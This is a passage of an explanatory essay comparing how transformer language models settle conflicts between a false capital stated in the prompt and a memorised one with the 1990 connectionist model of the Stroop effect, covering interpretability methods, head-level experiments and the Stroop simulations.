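# How transformers settle conflicts between contextual and memorised answers, compared with the Stroop model

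## How a transformer can hold two answers to one question

A language model can answer a factual question from the text of its prompt or from what training stored in its weights. The two usually agree. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote prompts that make them conflict. In one prompt, they state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. London is the *contextual answer*, the one given in the prompt, and Warsaw is the *memorised answer*, the one the model gives when nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

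Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, have traced components inside the model that push towards each answer. A small neural network model from 1990 had already accounted for a similar conflict in people, the Stroop effect, with two pathways of unequal strength that converge on shared response units. The question is how closely transformers match that mechanism.

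### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use). A stack of layers then revises the vector at every token position.

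Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones. A head *attends* to a token when it gives the token's position a large weight. The head gathers information from the positions it attends to and adds it to the vector at the current position. The MLP processes each position separately, so only heads can bring information about Poland to the position where the answer will appear.

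An attention head does two separable jobs, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Some of its weights determine where it attends, and others determine what information it moves from there. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and move different information from it.

The same paper stresses that everything adds. The running vector at a position, the *residual stream*, is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. If x is the stream at one position, and a and m are what the attention part and the MLP of layer ℓ contribute there, then

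x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and a(ℓ) is itself a sum with one term per head. Nothing in this arrangement forces one answer out when another arrives. One head can add a vector that favours London while another adds a vector that favours Warsaw, and both stay in the sum unless a later component cancels them.

After the last layer, a final matrix (the *unembedding*) turns the stream at the last position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. A function called softmax then produces probabilities: it exponentiates every logit and divides by the total. If each city is a single token, the total cancels when we compare the two:

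P(London) / P(Warsaw) = e^(logit of London − logit of Warsaw)

The exponent is the *logit difference*, which is positive when London is ahead and negative when Warsaw is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives because a component that adds a vector to the stream adds a definite amount to the logit difference. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model has contributed. The additivity is not quite exact, since a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, but it is close enough that most of the studies rely on it.

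### Copying and recall, each on its own

Researchers separately worked out how transformers copy from context and how they recall facts. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) noted this separation in *Competition of Mechanisms*, then studied how the two mechanisms compete.

Elhage and colleagues studied copying in toy transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. When such a head attended to a token, it raised that token's logit. Two-layer models can also contain *induction heads*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues later studied in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses those records to find a place where the current token occurred before, attends to the token that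 came next, and raises that token's logit, so a second A makes B more likely if B followed A earlier in the text.

Suppose a model has read that the capital of Poland is London and starts its reply with "The capital of Poland is". The same words preceded London earlier, so an induction head that matches on them attends to London and raises its logit, whether or not the sentence was true. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised facts don't help, and the rule of copying what followed an earlier match works for any tokens. They also proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. Their evidence for this is causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

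Copying is less uniform in larger models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) examined four models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and found some heads that copy token by token and others that copy whole words by their meaning. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it otherwise repeated verbatim.

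The standard account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple". They found that MLPs in the early layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens that score highest in this stream are words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. The researchers then zeroed the MLP outputs at that position, ten layers at a time. In GPT-2, doing this in the early layers cut the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

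Meanwhile, attention heads carry the relation ("is owned by") to the last position of the prompt. In later layers, other heads attend from that position back to the subject and extract the attribute that matches the relation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention layer's output had the predicted answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs.

Extraction transforms information as well as moving it. In the subject's residual stream the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and the attention output ranked it first. In roughly 30% of the GPT-2 extractions and 39% of those in GPT-J, some head's own weights mapped the subject to the attribute, so a head can store part of a fact as well as carry it. The main difference from copying is that a recall head promotes a word other than the one it attends to. On the Poland prompt it attends to "Poland", whereas a copying head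 attends to "London" and promotes that same word.

Later work has complicated most of the details of this sequence, though *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it, in outline, as the standard picture. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found heads in GPT-2 small that carry the country's name itself to the last position, where a later MLP converts it into the capital. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argued that several mechanisms add up to the answer. The role of early MLPs also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed that role for GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models.

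A fact does not seem to be stored in a single place either. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give her native language. For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set would also be enough.

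The founding studies are now old, and their models were small even for the time. Elhage and colleagues analysed a two-layer model when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Newer transformers keep the same basic design, so the terms "heads", "MLPs" and "residual streams" still apply to them, but findings about particular heads may not.

### Four ways to look inside

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques into observational ones, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses. Much of the disagreement about London and Warsaw arises because different claims rely on different kinds of evidence.

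**Reading an output as logits** is observational. Every component adds to the same stream, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to one component's output alone. Yu and colleagues projected a head's output onto the directions for London and Warsaw and subtracted one result from the other, which gives the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Applying the unembedding to the whole stream partway up the layers is called the *logit lens*. The method takes little compute, but its results are easy to over-interpret. Ortu and colleagues warn that it can mislead in early layers. It also shows only what a component adds to the stream, which a later layer may cancel. A head may also determine the result without adding anything towards either city, by changing where a later head attends.

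**Ablation** removes a component's output to see what changes. The simplest way is to set the output to zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components depend on the average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar prompts. Yu and colleagues multiplied part of a head's computation by a factor, where 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its effect and a negative number reverses it.

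All these versions of ablation have the problem of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the one removed. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then have John hand a drink to someone, so the missing last word should be "Mary". Some heads copied the right name only after the researchers ablated the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

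**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation substituted, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch tests for information about the landmark and not for anything the prompts share. Likewise, if the second prompt had Madrid where the first had London, patching would find components that carry the contextual answer but miss any that respond only to Poland.

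Pasting an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and pasting in the other direction tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree. Spoiling one of two heads changes nothing if either is enough by itself, and restoring only one changes nothing if the model needs both.

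Wang and colleagues introduced **path patching**, which lets a change reach only a chosen target, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. This separates a component's direct effect from its effects through other heads. On the Mary and John sentences, patching the direct paths to the logits identified a few late heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it. Patching the paths into the part of those heads that determines where they attend identified four more heads, which affect the answer mainly by steering the copying heads away from "John".

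### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model reads the Poland prompt, and a researcher measures how much each component adds to the London-minus-Warsaw logit difference at the last position. A *context head*, which favours the contextual answer, adds 2.0, and a *memory head*, which favours the memorised answer, subtracts 1.5. The other components add a total of 0.2.

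| Run | Context head | Memory head | Everything else | Logit difference | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | about 2 to 1 for London |
| Without the memory head | +2.0 | removed | +0.2 | +2.2 | about 9 to 1 for London |
| Without the context head | removed | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 | about 3.7 to 1 for Warsaw |

The odds of London over Warsaw are the exponential of London's margin, so they are about 2.0 in the intact model (e^0.7) and about 9.0 with the memory head removed (e^2.2). London wins in the intact model, but Warsaw's support is still part of the sum and reduces the margin. Removing the memory head more than quadruples the odds, but London wins either way, so an experimenter who recorded only which city came first would see no effect.

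A real model might not follow this arithmetic exactly. If backup heads restored 70% of the memory head's lost contribution, the logit difference would be 1.15 instead of 2.2, and the odds would be about 3 to 1. The −1.5 is also ambiguous, because a head could produce it either by raising Warsaw's logit by 1.5 or by lowering London's by 1.5. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at each logit separately.

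## The 1990 Stroop model and what would count as a match

In the invented example, the memory head reduced London's lead without changing which city came first. People show similar interference in the Stroop task, which the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. A participant sees a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red ink, and must either name the ink colour or read the word. Capitals mark the printed word and quotation marks the spoken response. The right answer to GREEN in red ink is "red" when naming the ink and "green" when reading the word.

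*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) summarises the main results before modelling them. Reading a colour word takes about 350 to 450 milliseconds, and naming a colour takes about 550 to 650. A conflicting word usually slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds compared with a control such as a row of red Xs, an effect called *interference*. A matching word (RED in red ink) speeds colour naming by only about 20 to 50 milliseconds, which is called *facilitation*. The ink colour has almost no effect on reading, whether or not it matches the word.

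These results are very reliable. Words interfere even when they appear above a patch of colour instead of in coloured ink. A theory has to explain more than these results, however. In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) reviewed some 400 studies and identified 18 dependable findings.

Stroop's paper, reprinted in 1992, cites Cattell and Lund, who thought people name colours more slowly than they read because they practise it less. It also cites Brown, who concluded in 1915 that practice was not the reason and that naming colours involves a "radically different" process of association. In the 1990 model, as in Cattell's account, the difference comes from practice, and the model's critics later made an argument much like Brown's.

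### Why speed and automaticity were not enough

Speed alone does not explain the Stroop effect. The simplest explanation is a race between reading and colour naming. Reading is faster, so the word reaches the response stage first and interferes with naming the colour, while the colour arrives too late to interfere with reading. Giving the colour a head start should then reverse the effect. In 1982, Glaser and Glaser showed the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, about twice the usual advantage of reading over naming, and it still did not interfere with reading.

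A second explanation divides mental processes into automatic ones, which are fast and happen whether or not we attend to them, and controlled ones, which are slow and need attention. Posner and Snyder applied this division to the Stroop task in 1975. They held that reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled, so people cannot stop themselves reading but can easily refrain from naming a colour. This would explain the Glasers' result, because a colour has no effect unless someone starts to name it.

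It doesn't explain an experiment that MacLeod and Dunbar published in 1988. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names and had them practise for 20 days. They then showed the shapes in ink whose colour matched or conflicted with the new names, and asked people to name either the shape or the ink colour.

| Practice | Speed of shape naming | Effect of shapes on colour naming | Effect of colours on shape naming |
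|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (72 trials per shape) | Over 100 ms slower than colour naming | None | Interference and some facilitation |
| 5 days (504 trials) | Faster than on day 1 | Interference | Interference and facilitation |
| 20 days (2,520 trials) | Slightly faster than colour naming | Large interference, a little facilitation | Much smaller than before |

Colour naming looks controlled when it competes with word reading, because it is slower and suffers interference without causing any. When it competes with shape naming on the first day, it is faster and causes interference without suffering any, so it counts as automatic by the usual criteria. It then loses that status as people practise naming the shapes. Which task interferes with the other must therefore depend on a relation between the two tasks that changes gradually.

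Cohen and colleagues proposed that whether a process looks automatic or controlled depends on the relative strength of two pathways. They allowed that some processing is controlled in a deeper sense. For example, a person who has just learned that a certain shape means "orange" may recall the word by remembering that the shape looks like Florida. They called such slow, improvised routes *indirect*, and kept the model mainly to *direct* routes that practice has already built.

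### Building the network

The basic network has twelve units, each with an activation between 0 and 1. Four input units stand for red ink, green ink, the word RED and the word GREEN. The two ink units feed a pair of intermediate units in the colour pathway, and the two word units feed another pair in the word pathway. All four intermediate units feed two response units, "red" and "green". The remaining two are task demand units, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word".

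Activity flows only forwards. On each cycle, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results:

net input to unit j = sum over i of (activation of i × weight from i to j) + bias of j

A positive weight excites and a negative weight inhibits. The unit does not respond to this total at once. It keeps a running average,

average(t) = τ × net input(t) + (1 − τ) × average(t−1)

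and passes the average through the logistic function to get its activation:

activation(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−average(t)))

With τ = 0.1, the average closes a tenth of the remaining gap on each cycle, so it takes about seven cycles to get halfway to a new steady input. This gives the network a time course, which it needs to model reaction times.

The logistic function also produces the effect of attention. It is steepest where the input is 0 and nearly flat where the input is strongly negative or positive. Every intermediate unit has a bias of about −4, which keeps it on the flat part. Switching on a task demand unit adds 4 to the input of both intermediate units in its pathway, bringing it to 0. The same added input of 2.2 then raises activation from 0.50 to 0.90 in the attended pathway, but only from about 0.02 to 0.14 in the unattended one.

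A task demand unit adds the same amount to both units in its pathway, so it carries no information about red or green and changes only how strongly that pathway responds. The model does not cover how people turn an instruction into the right setting of the task demand units. It also leaves out conflict monitoring, which is the process of detecting a conflict and adjusting attention in response.

The response comes from two evidence accumulators, one for each answer, which start at 0. On every cycle each adds a random amount whose average is

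0.1 × (activation of its own response unit − activation of the strongest rival)

The first evidence accumulator to reach 1.0 determines the response. The number of cycles this takes represents the reaction time, which Cohen and colleagues converted to milliseconds by linear regression. The speed of an answer depends on how far its activation exceeds that of its strongest competitor.

The model represents practice as the amount of training. Before training, the connections from inputs to intermediate units had moderate weights of +2 and −2, on the assumption that people can tell colours and word forms apart before they can name them. The connections to the responses started with small random weights. The researchers trained the network by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight to reduce the error in the output. Every word appeared in each pass through the training set, but each colour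 had only a one in ten chance of appearing, so the network saw words about ten times as often as colours. It never saw a word and a colour together, so its responses to conflicting stimuli come from what it learned about each separately.

Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave similar results once the researchers adjusted other settings to compensate, so the fit is not evidence for any particular amount of practice.

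### GREEN in red ink

The trained weights are simple enough to calculate with by hand. Wiles, Chenery and colleagues reproduce them in a diagram of the network in *Effects of Damage to the CDM Stroop Model*. The connections from input to intermediate units have weights of 2.2 in the colour pathway and 2.6 in the word pathway. Those from intermediate to response units have weights of 1.3 in the colour pathway and 2.5 in the word pathway. Each weight is positive towards the matching unit and negative towards the other. A worked calculation in a footnote to the 1990 paper gives the input weights as 2.20 and 2.63, which agrees with the diagram. The figures that follow are calculated from these published weights for a settled network without noise.

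When the model has to name the ink of the word GREEN printed in red, the colour task unit is on, so the two intermediate colour units rest at an input of 0. Red ink raises one to +2.2 and lowers the other to −2.2, which gives activations of 0.90 and 0.10. The first excites "red" with weight 1.3 and the second inhibits it with weight −1.3, so the colour pathway contributes 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.04 to "red".

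The word pathway receives no attention, so its units rest at −4. The word GREEN brings one of them to −1.4 and the other to −6.6, giving activations of 0.198 and 0.001. The difference is small, but the outgoing weights are large, so the word pathway contributes −2.5 × (0.198 − 0.001) = −0.49 to "red". The total input to "red" is 0.55, which the logistic function converts to an activation of 0.63.

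| Task and stimulus | From the colour pathway | From the word pathway | Total input to "red" | Activation of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name red ink, no word | +1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Name red ink, word GREEN | +1.04 | −0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Name red ink, word RED | +1.04 | +0.49 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| Read RED, no colour | 0 | +2.15 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Read RED in green ink | −0.18 | +2.15 | 1.97 | 0.88 |
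| Read RED in red ink | +0.18 | +2.15 | 2.34 | 0.91 |

The table shows all the main Stroop results. Word reading produces a stronger response than colour naming. A conflicting word lowers the activation of "red" by about 0.11 during colour naming, while a conflicting colour lowers it by only about 0.02 during word reading.

Interference also exceeds facilitation, although the word adds or subtracts the same 0.49. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1, so "red" has less room to rise than to fall. The accumulators widen the difference. In colour naming, "red" leads "green" by 0.27 in conflict, 0.48 in the control and 0.64 in agreement. Ignoring the time the network takes to settle, an accumulator would need about 37, 21 and 16 cycles. Conflict therefore adds about 16 cycles and agreement removes about 5, a ratio of about three. *Learning and Automaticity*, a teaching exercise on the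 model by McAuley and Wiles (1998), lists approximate human times of 860 milliseconds in conflict, 650 in the control and 570 in agreement. In those times, the slowdown from conflict is between two and three times the speedup from agreement.

Earlier theorists had proposed separate mechanisms for interference and facilitation because the two differ in size, but in the 1990 model a single mechanism produces both. Cohen and colleagues had included the logistic function for other reasons, so this result is more persuasive than if they had added the function to produce the difference.

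An unattended word has 2.7 times as much influence on the response as an unattended colour. Without attention, the word's intermediate units differ by about 0.20 and the colour's by about 0.14. This modest gap is multiplied by a larger difference in the weights to the responses, which are 2.5 for the word and 1.3 for the colour. The ceiling also helps reading, because a loss of 0.18 would lower "red" by about 0.04 from the weaker colour-naming level of 1.04, but lowers it by only about half that from 2.15.

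If both pathways had full attention, the word would contribute −2.15 against the colour's +1.04, "red" would settle near 0.25, and the network would respond "green". Strength determines how much each pathway can interfere, but the weaker colour pathway can control the response only when the instruction, acting through the task demand units, favours it.

### The rest of the simulations

Cohen and colleagues ran five more simulations, most of them on results that the race and the automatic/controlled division had trouble with.

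When they switched on the colour before the word, as the Glasers had, the colour still affected reading only slightly. A head start gives a weak, unattended signal more time to build up, but the signal levels off at a low value. The model did not fully match the human results, because early colours had no effect on people's reading. Words that appeared more than 200 milliseconds early also interfered very little with people's colour naming, whereas in the model the interference from early words grew. The researchers suggested that people get used to the early stimulus, a process the model lacks.

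For the shape experiment, they added a third pathway with untrained connections to the responses, and gave it as many training trials per shape as MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had received. Early in training, colours interfered with shape naming, but by the end, shapes interfered with colour naming. The early result reversed the usual Stroop pattern, in which words interfere with colour naming. Only the competing pathway was different, as no connection in the colour pathway had yet changed.

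Two details count against the model here. It learned shape naming too slowly at first, and matched people only after the researchers added an indirect route with preset weights. At the middle stage, when the two tasks were about equally strong, people showed substantial interference in both directions but the model showed little. This low interference was a robust property of the model, and the researchers left the mismatch as an open problem.

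Another simulation varied attention by changing the activation of the task demand units. Less attention slowed both colour naming and word reading, so even a strong process like reading depends on attention to some degree. Colour naming needed more attention when it competed with a word than when it competed with a newly learned shape.

The last simulation examined which words interfere most. In a 1985 experiment by Dunbar, people named pictures of five animals while ignoring a printed word. Naming took 657 milliseconds in the control condition, 781 when the word was another of the five animals, and 748 when it was an animal outside the set, such as GOAT. The model reproduced this pattern (664, 777 and 750) when the response units for animals outside the set were given a small negative bias of −0.1. Attention can thus also act on the responses themselves, favouring eligible answers over others.

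The model is small but hard to reproduce. Wiles and colleagues at first got less interference than the 1990 paper reports. They came closest when they gave the network 12 cycles to prepare for the task, although the paper describes letting it settle fully. They also set the accumulator noise to 0.01, correcting the paper's erroneous value of 0.1. The calculation above leaves out noise and timing, so neither problem affects it.

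They found a more serious gap in how the model makes mistakes. People sometimes say the word when they should name the ink colour, and people with early Alzheimer's disease do so more often. In the model, whatever one accumulator gains on average the other loses, so a wrong answer can hardly ever reach the threshold. The model explains why some correct answers are slow, while much of the work on language models concerns which answer the model gives.

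### A dispute about more than two colours

Because the model is so explicit, it was easy to test, and Roelofs (2003) lists several papers that did. The criticism most relevant to language models came from Kanne and colleagues (1998), in *Explorations of Cohen, Dunbar, and McClelland's (1990) Connectionist Model of Stroop Performance*. They increased the number of possible responses beyond two, which widened the gap between slow colour naming and fast reading in people but narrowed it in the model. They concluded that naming and reading differ in kind, as Brown had argued in 1915, and that no model that gives both the same architecture can therefore fully capture the task.

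Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998), in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task*, replied that the critics had left out part of the theory. Attention is supposed to put all the relevant units at the steepest part of the logistic curve, where their resting activation is 0.5. With two responses, the response units start there automatically because excitation and inhibition cancel, but with three or four, inhibition outweighs excitation and they start on a flatter part of the curve. The critics had also trained a separate network for each number of colours, though a participant uses the same brain for every version of the task.

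The reply used the critics' four-colour weights and added biases that brought the relevant response units back to 0.5. It also strengthened the effect of attention and made the units for unused colours and words less responsive. The gap between naming and reading then grew with the number of colours, as it does in people, from about 10.2 cycles with two colours to 11.5 with four, averaged over the three conditions. But compared with people, naming still slowed too little, reading slowed too much, and facilitation was too large.

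Cohen and colleagues conceded a deeper limitation in the same reply. In the 1990 model, evidence for one answer is also evidence against the others, because each pathway carries inhibition forwards. This works well for two opposed answers but badly for many. In their example, three letters are smudged, so the first could be R or P, the second E or F, and the third D or B. Only RED is a word, but if every possible letter inhibits the words it doesn't fit as much as it excites those it does, the support for RED cancels out. The remedy is to let the pathways only excite and have the alternatives within each layer inhibit one another. Six years earlier, *A parallel distributed processing approach to automaticity* (Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1992) had already listed this arrangement among its general principles and described competition within layers as something the Stroop model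 still lacked.

The exchange doesn't undermine the model's explanation of the two-colour task, but that explanation is less secure when there are more possible answers, and a language model chooses among its whole vocabulary. A transformer head can also raise London's logit without lowering Warsaw's. No pathway in the two-response network can do the equivalent, because its weights to "red" and "green" mirror each other, so raising one response lowers the other. A match with transformers should therefore not depend on this mirroring.

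### What would count as a match

The 1990 paper contains a specific model and a broader framework. In the model, the pathways meet only at the response units. In the broader framework, they can meet at any stage after the senses have registered the input, and they interfere wherever they need different patterns of activity in the same units. Cohen and colleagues also found interference between two words that passed through the same pathway. If contextual and memorised information collided in a transformer's middle layers, that would contradict the model but fit the framework. Almost any network with shared parts would fit the framework, so the comparison is informative only if it uses the specific model.

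Convergence on a shared output should not count as a match, though it is the most obvious resemblance between the two systems. In the Stroop network two pathways converge on the same response units, and in a transformer the memory heads and context heads converge on the same logits. But every component of a transformer adds to one residual stream, so components that favour London and components that favour Warsaw would converge on the logits whatever mechanism they belonged to. For the same reason, it proves little that one contribution subtracts from another, as the −0.49 subtracts from the 1.04 above.

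The imbalance between interference and facilitation is nearly as uninformative. If we consider only the two cities, London's share of the probability is

P(London) / (P(London) + P(Warsaw)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference))

which is the logistic function again. When London is ahead, equal pushes for and against it will always move its share down by more than they move it up. Anyone who measures probabilities will find the Stroop imbalance in any transformer.

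Four other properties of the model could be absent from a transformer, so the studies in the following sections can test for them.

| Property | In the Stroop model | A transformer would match if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | Colour and word have their own intermediate units | Different components carried the contextual and memorised answers, and removing one set left the other's contribution intact |
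| Strength from practice | More training gives a pathway larger weights, and relative strength decides which task suffers | Answers or operations that training had practised more pushed harder and were harder to override |
| Control before the routes meet | The instruction makes one pathway more responsive without favouring either answer | Some earlier component changed how strongly each route contributed, without itself promoting London or Warsaw |
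| Interference at the response | Each pathway carries the same signal with or without conflict, and the cost arises when they combine | The context heads wrote the same thing whether or not the model remembered a different answer, and likewise for the memory heads |

One test for separate routes is to delete one and check whether the other changes. Deleting the word pathway from the Stroop network turns a conflict trial into a control trial and leaves the colour signal at exactly 1.04. In a transformer, backup heads may respond to a deletion (self-repair), so a change in the remaining route does not by itself prove that the two were mixed. A head that is necessary for both answers would be better evidence against separation.

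Practice is the hardest property to carry over. The memorised answer, Warsaw, fits well enough, because training text pairs it with Poland many times, much as the Stroop network's training paired RED with "red". But training has not linked Poland to London, the contextual answer. It has given the model practice at copying from context in general, and this particular pair is new. In the Stroop theory, such a pair belongs to the indirect routes, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in their 1998 reply that highly novel associations bring "distinctly different mechanisms" into play. On this property, then, the contextual answer is not a close counterpart of either ink colour or word. The Stroop network's training also included no conflicts, whereas a language model's training text presumably contains plenty of contradictions, so it may have given the model practice at resolving them.

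Whether a component counts as control depends on where it acts as much as on its effect. A counterpart of the task demand units has to change the balance between context and memory, whichever two cities are in conflict. A component that only added to London's logit would make the model follow the prompt, but it would not qualify, because it would favour London rather than the prompt as a source. A bias towards city names in general would not qualify either, since it resembles the last simulation's preference for eligible responses. In a transformer the instruction is part of the prompt, so the counterpart would have to derive its setting from the same stream of tokens that supplies London.

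To locate the interference, a researcher has to compare each route with and without a conflict. In the Stroop network, red ink gives the intermediate colour units activations of 0.90 and 0.10 whether the word is GREEN, RED or absent. If a context head attended less to "London" because the transformer had already recalled Warsaw, the interference would have arisen earlier than the Stroop model allows, even if the final logits matched its predictions. The size of the interference also needs a different measure. A standard transformer passes through the same number of layers for every token, so it has no direct equivalent of a slow answer, and the nearest equivalent is a smaller logit difference.

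## Memory heads and context heads in the world-capitals task

The Poland prompt comes from a set of prompts that state false capitals. Two research groups have used these prompts to look for counterparts of the Stroop model's colour and word pathways. Their work bears on whether the contextual and memorised answers take separate routes through a transformer, and whether practice determines how strong each route is.

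### When the real capital wins

Yu and colleagues paired each country with the capital of every other country, which gave 62,992 prompts. Each prompt states a false capital, asks for the country's capital in a question marked "Q:", and ends with "A:". The model then wrote a sentence, which the researchers counted as contextual if it contained the city from the prompt and as memorised if it contained the real capital.

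The experiments mainly used Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so it was possible to count how often each country and city appears in the 210 million training documents. The more often a country appears, the more often the model gives its real capital. The model is also more likely to repeat a false capital that appears rarely, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, than one that appears often, such as Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, give the memorised answer more often. This shift begins with the countries mentioned most often and reaches rarer ones as model size increases.

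The effect of the country fits the Stroop model's account of practice, but the effect of the city is harder to explain. The language model has had far more practice at producing "Beijing" than "Palikir", yet Beijing loses to the memorised answer more often. This is possibly because Beijing is strongly linked to China, so a prompt that places it in Poland contradicts two well-practised facts instead of one.

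### Turning down a single head

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that Pythia-1.4b answered from the context and 100 that it answered from memory. They calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads adds directly to the logit difference between the two cities. The pattern varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one answer. They then multiplied each candidate head's output by a range of factors and kept the memory head and the context head with the strongest effects.

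The chosen memory head was head 7 in layer 15 (15.7). Scaling it by −0.7 raised contextual answers from 26% to 86.2% of the full dataset and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. In the invented example from the first section, removing the memory head's −1.5 raised the odds of London to about 9 to 1. Multiplying its output by −0.7 would turn −1.5 into +1.05 and raise the odds to about 26 to 1. So the result shows that changing head 15.7's output can strongly affect the answer, but not how much the head contributes without intervention.

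Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was much harder. Amplifying head 15.7 raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to about 50%. Amplifying the context head, in layer 19, raised the share of contextual answers by 12 percentage points, far less than reversing the memory head did. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to strengthen recall, because MLPs hold much of the factual knowledge.

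They also looked at what head 15.7 can write to the residual stream. Its weights limit it to certain directions, and the unembedding turns each direction into a list of words. One direction gives "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", and another gives "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The context head's directions give no such clusters of words. Head 15.7 therefore seems to promote words about places, and the researchers found no sign that it represents truth in general.

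That would explain why the intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, such as which company developed the Apple A5 chip. With the same heads and factors, it made both contextual and memorised answers rarer and invalid answers more common.

An appendix to the paper further complicates the main result. Before the intervention, 7,961 of the model's replies began "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did (91% of the dataset), and 92% of those gave the contextual answer, making up nearly all the contextual answers. When a reply opens with the same words as the false statement, induction heads can match those words exactly and copy what followed them.

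The intervention on head 15.7 may therefore have worked largely by changing how the reply began. Many of the original replies began with a place name, such as "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". If the head promotes place names in general, reversing it would discourage such openings and favour "The", after which the model could complete the reply by copying from the prompt. Yu and colleagues likewise suspect that the intervention shifts what the model copies, from the country's name to the false capital, but say that this needs more experiments. On this account, the head would not be a dedicated pathway for the memorised answer "Warsaw".

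In another sample of prompts, the researchers found that head 11.11 also had a similar effect, although its directions did not translate into recognisable groups of words.

### Three stages, with the conflict in the last

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used the same task to study where in the model the two answers conflict. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the false statement, so the context in every prompt contradicted a fact the model had memorised. Most of their analysis used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads, and they found similar trends in GPT-J.

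They first disabled whole components by setting the output of the MLPs or attention blocks to zero at one element of the prompt, such as the country or the false capital, over about five layers at a time. Removing early MLPs greatly reduced the probability of the answer, while removing late ones made almost no difference. Attention mattered most at the last position, in the middle and late layers. When they applied the unembedding to each layer's attention and MLP outputs at that position, the final answer ranked first far more often for attention than for MLPs, mainly from layer 24 onwards.

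Next they stopped the last position from attending to one element of the prompt at a time. Blocking attention to the relation in the question ("capital of") made the answer worse in the early to middle layers, and blocking attention to the country in the question made it worse in slightly later layers.

From the middle layers on, the false statement became important. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, while blocking the country's name in the same statement made it less likely. So on the Poland prompt, the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" supports both answers, because heads copy "London" from it and recall Warsaw partly from the word "Poland".

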